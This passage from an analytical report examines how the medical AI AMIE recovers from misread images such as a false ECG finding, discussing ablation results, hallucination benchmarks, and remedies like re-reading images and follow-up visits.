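| Gives full weight to all three answers and withdraws the false finding | 8:1 | 89% |

Even if AMIE uses all three answers perfectly, it reaches only a 50% probability for the correct diagnosis. It would need five such answers to reach 80%. Withdrawing the false finding helps as much as three good answers, so one successful check of the image can do more than a long series of questions.

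The three answers would probably yield less than the eightfold gain in the example, which treats them as independent. Moving furniture and soreness under pressure both suggest a strained chest wall, so the second answer adds less once AMIE has the first.

Top-3 accuracy would not show any of these differences, because with only two candidates, costochondritis is in the top three in every row, even at 6%.

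It is unclear which row best describes AMIE. Tests with planted errors suggest that models often fail to question false information already in their context. *MHB*, a benchmark that 60 physicians helped to validate, inserts false details into medical dialogues and case reports. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a hallucination rate of 29.1%, and some open-source models exceeded 57%. Omar and colleagues planted false details, including physical and radiological signs, in their written cases, and models often accepted those details too. In both tests the researchers supplied the false details, whereas AMIE would have to question a finding of its own.

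### Evidence that the structure helps AMIE

Saab and colleagues compared AMIE with and without the structure in simulated consultations. This is a better test of the structure's effect than comparing AMIE with the PCPs, who differ from it in many other ways. The simpler version used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with instructions for each medical field, but it had no separate phases and no questions based on AMIE's uncertainty. An auto-rater scored both versions on documents, ECGs and two collections of skin photographs.

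In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the simpler version and the second is for AMIE with the structure.

| Cases | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical documents | 89% → 98% | 93% → 98% | 96% → 98% | 0% → 4% |
| ECGs (PTB-XL) | 20% → 28% | 32% → 44% | 46% → 61% | 0% → 1% |
| Skin (PAD-UFES-20) | 75% → 84% | 79% → 85% | 86% → 90% | 0% → 0% |
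| Skin (SCIN) | 49% → 54% | 54% → 61% | 71% → 74% | 1% → 1% |

Top-1 accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points on all four sets. Structured reasoning seems to have helped in different ways. On documents, the simpler version already listed the right condition in 96% of cases, so the structure mostly moved it to the top. On ECGs, the structure put the right condition on the list in 15 more cases per 100.

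The auto-rater's scores give only limited support to the obvious explanation, better questioning. On a five-point scale for gathering information, the structure raised the score from 4.00 to 4.17 for documents and from 4.00 to 4.03 for ECGs. But the scale mostly measures open questions, listening and attention to the patient's concerns, so it could miss a single well-chosen question that settles the diagnosis.

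The hallucination rate did not fall on any of the four sets, and on documents it rose from 0% to 4%. Saab and colleagues call the rates negligible and acknowledge that they are sometimes higher with the structure. The significance of the rise depends on the number of conversations. With 50 per version, 4% is two hallucinations, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). With 200 per version, it is eight, and chance would be an unlikely explanation (p < 0.01). The auto-rater is also a weak judge of misread images. Still, the results provide no evidence that the structure prevents false statements, so any benefit would have to come from limiting their effects.

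The ablation did not measure that benefit. Measuring it would require comparing the accuracy of both versions after a false finding, but the simpler version had a hallucination rate of 0% on three of the four sets, so it had almost no errors to recover from. Higher overall accuracy could come from better recovery, but also from better diagnosis in consultations that never contained an error.

Two other tests are related to the question but don't answer it. In one, Saab and colleagues varied the simulated patients' personalities, demographics and minor details of their histories, and AMIE's accuracy hardly changed. They deliberately left the clinical facts intact, so the test shows that AMIE tolerates harmless variation but not whether it tolerates false findings.

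In the other test, AMIE with images and a conversation was more accurate on all four sets than the underlying model with images alone. This suggests that a history contains enough information to reduce the effect of a misreading, although the images-only version also lacked the structured reasoning. Saab and colleagues stress that AMIE checks the images and the conversation against each other rather than just adding them up as independent evidence. This can expose a contradiction, but it can also lead AMIE to interpret each in light of the other, which is how the three answers in the odds example lose their value.

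#### Other explanations for the smaller loss

AMIE's smaller loss of accuracy could come from the underlying model's broad medical knowledge. A doctor who misreads an ECG may not think of a rare alternative, while a model that has learned from far more medical text may still list it. Kim and colleagues provide indirect support in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models with specialised medical training, a difference they attribute to the general models' wide knowledge and reasoning ability. Their comparison included no physicians, though. Knowledge also cannot be the whole explanation, because both versions of AMIE in the ablation used the same model.

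Longer lists are a weaker explanation, because the result about false findings covers only the first three conditions listed. Considering more conditions could still change which ones make the top three. After reporting ST elevation, a physician might list three heart conditions, while a system that has to find at least five candidates might consider a chest wall condition and rank it third.

In the study with actors, AMIE's advantage over the PCPs in diagnostic accuracy was statistically significant only for clinical documents, not for ECGs or skin photographs. If the structure mainly helped AMIE recover from misread images, its advantage should be clearest where images are hardest to read, so the result does not support that explanation for its higher accuracy. Saab and colleagues point out that each type had fewer cases than the study as a whole, so a real advantage may have gone undetected.

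A difference in the difficulty or importance of the misread images could also produce the smaller loss without any help from the structure.

### Reasoning about text and reasoning about images

Evidence from other models is much stronger for text than for images. Kim and colleagues tested 11 models with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The version they describe adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. Chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, though this figure doesn't measure how large the reductions were. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, so the share of wrong answers fell by at least three quarters.

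None of the seven tasks uses an image. Three test reasoning by having the model judge a randomly suggested answer, recognise that none of the options is correct, or notice that a question is nonsense. In the other four, the model has to match medical publications with their titles, identification numbers or web links. Citing the wrong article counts as a hallucination in this test, but it has little in common with misreading an ECG.

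The three reasoning tasks resemble what AMIE does when it validates a diagnosis, because both require questioning a claim that may be wrong. Step-by-step reasoning could therefore help AMIE notice that a reported ST elevation does not fit the history. But physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to gaps in knowledge.

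#### Errors that come from perception

Reasoning helps less when a model fails to detect the relevant detail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) consists of questions that people find easy. Most of the models' mistakes came from perception, and additional reasoning corrected far fewer visual errors than text errors.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at visual questions by cause. Perception errors accounted for 53%, wrong inferences about things not directly visible for 41%, and faulty logic for only 5%. The most common single failure, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue.

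These were everyday images, and medical errors may differ. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* found that faulty reasoning caused more wrong diagnoses than faulty perception did. Better reasoning could therefore improve medical diagnosis considerably while leaving most false findings in place. AMIE's ablation fits that pattern, since accuracy rose but the hallucination rate did not fall.

*SOMA* (2026) tests how well models understand body movements in video. With reasoning, most models improved on questions about motion, which often involve counting or telling similar movements apart. On questions about body position, which depend most on perception, most models changed very little or got worse. *SOMA* concludes that reasoning helps after a model has observed the evidence but cannot make up for a failure to observe it.

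Reading an ECG involves both kinds of task. To estimate heart rate, a model can count the beats in a strip of known length and multiply, and writing out the steps should help if it can detect the beats. But if it cannot detect whether the ST segment is elevated, reasoning for longer gives it no new information about the segment.

#### Reasoning that builds on a misreading

Structured reasoning has reduced errors in some work with images. Kim and colleagues' review includes chain-of-medical-thought, a method that breaks the reading of a chest X-ray or CT scan into a series of questions. The model identifies the type of image, the organs, their size and the location of any abnormality before it gives an overall impression. The method reduced severe hallucinations by 38% compared with ordinary report generation, on a score that covers both invented and missed diseases.

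In this method, each answer becomes part of the next question. If the model wrongly reports an abnormality in the right lung, that error is part of its input when it considers symptoms and when it writes its conclusion. The order still has an advantage over AMIE's, because the model describes the scan before it names a disease, while AMIE may already have a provisional diagnosis when it first sees the image.

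As a chain of reasoning gets longer, the model may also rely more on its own text and less on the image, because it generates each new word from the image and all the text so far. The experiments by Bhowal, Wu and their colleagues show that reasoning can carry forward an error about an image, but they do not show that length alone is harmful.

### The value of structure in newer models

The ablation used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the benefit may differ for newer models. One reason is that they have less room to improve, since a model that is wrong 5% of the time can gain at most five percentage points. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, recent models typically started with few hallucinations and made moderate but consistent gains from step-by-step prompting. Older models started with many more, and some also gained from web searches or more careful instructions.

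Newer models may also interpret images more accurately without any added structure. When Saab and colleagues chose a model for AMIE, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched or outperformed the larger but older Gemini 1.5 Pro on every test of reading medical images and documents. Such improvements can prevent false findings, which most of AMIE's steps can only address after they occur.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of different structures. It describes a later version of AMIE that plans treatment over several visits, using software that forces the model to fill in a fixed template with an analysis of the case, goals and a plan that cites clinical guidelines. A template guarantees that the model completes every field, but the entries can still be false. A field for image findings could even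 encourage the model to invent one if the template had no option for "cannot tell".

The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports a test on 20 scenarios, each with three visits. Structured reasoning produced better plans than simple step-by-step reasoning, and writing several drafts before the final version improved them further. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged the plans and rated the AI plans above the reference plans 75% to 95% of the time under every method. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that such judges tend to favour long answers and machine-written text. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the win rates, though the judge's bias towards detail may also favour more elaborate methods.

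Writing several drafts would not necessarily protect against a false finding. AMIE writes up to four at the same time, and if the case description wrongly reports ST elevation on an ECG, all four start from that error. Agreement among them would be little evidence that the ECG shows it.

Liévin and colleagues expect that the most powerful methods may let the model adjust the amount of reasoning to the task, as newer "thinking" models attempt to do. A fixed sequence of steps would then add less. But some of AMIE's steps, such as asking the patient a question or requesting a second photograph, bring in information that even a much better model could not work out from the first photograph.

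### Checking the image again

The odds example suggests that the best remedy is to find and withdraw the false finding. One way is to have the model read the image again. AMIE may refer to an image again when answering the patient's follow-up questions, but by then the conversation contains its earlier description and diagnosis. A second reading would be more independent if the software sent only the image to a fresh copy of the model, without the symptoms or the first description. Saab and colleagues do not describe such a step.

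Even this check would miss an error that the model makes every time it reads the same image. Suppose a second reading removes the false ST elevation in half of cases, and AMIE gives full weight to the patient's three answers. The probability of costochondritis is then 89% when the check succeeds and 50% when it fails, or about 69% on average, which is a large improvement that requires only one more reading.

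The second reading can also be wrong. If the ECG shows ST elevation and the model withdraws that finding, the patient may go home with a dangerous heart condition. When two readings differ, it is safer to tell the patient that the finding is uncertain and ask a clinician to look at the tracing than to accept the later reading automatically.

Requesting another image works better when the problem is the photograph than when the model cannot read that type of image well. A new picture in better light has different blur and shadows, so the model is less likely to repeat the same mistake. If a patient has photographed an ECG on a screen, AMIE could ask for the original file, though some patients have only one copy of a test result. Under the MUH rubric, specialists judged whether a reasonable clinician would have asked for more images and, if so, how fully the doctor had done so.

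Another option is to train the model to read images better. Saab and colleagues trained Gemini 2.0 Flash on simulated consultations and on questions about skin photographs, ECGs and documents. Diagnostic accuracy improved significantly for ECGs, where the model had been weakest, but not for skin photographs or documents. According to the preprint's text, management plans became less appropriate for skin and ECG cases, although a figure caption describes the ECG plans as better. Saab and colleagues kept the original model, partly because they suspected that training on a small dataset had damaged the new version's general abilities.

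Kim and colleagues describe a method in which a model repeatedly checks its answer against its own medical knowledge and revises it. The method reduced critical hallucinations by 41% in childhood cancer cases. It can catch a claim that contradicts medical knowledge, such as an infarct in a part of the brain that does not exist. It is less useful against a false report of ST elevation, because a model can define ST elevation correctly and still report it in a normal tracing.

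Follow-up visits can also provide independent evidence. In the study by Liévin and colleagues, AMIE and 21 PCPs each saw simulated patients three times and learned about new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment. If AMIE had wrongly diagnosed pericarditis from an ECG, it would have reason to reconsider when the patient did not improve on treatment. At the third visit, specialists judged 98% of AMIE's plans and 89% of the PCPs' plans free of significant errors. The study did not test whether AMIE could recover from misreading an image, and a patient with a dangerous condition might not be able to wait for a third visit.

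Correcting a false finding also means correcting any advice the patient has already received because of it. Saab and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's fixed phases can be too rigid when important information emerges after it has presented a plan, such as an allergy the patient mentions late. A clearer photograph showing that an earlier finding was false would raise the same difficulty at that stage, because AMIE would have to revisit the diagnosis, remove the finding from its notes and tell the patient which parts of its earlier advice no longer apply.
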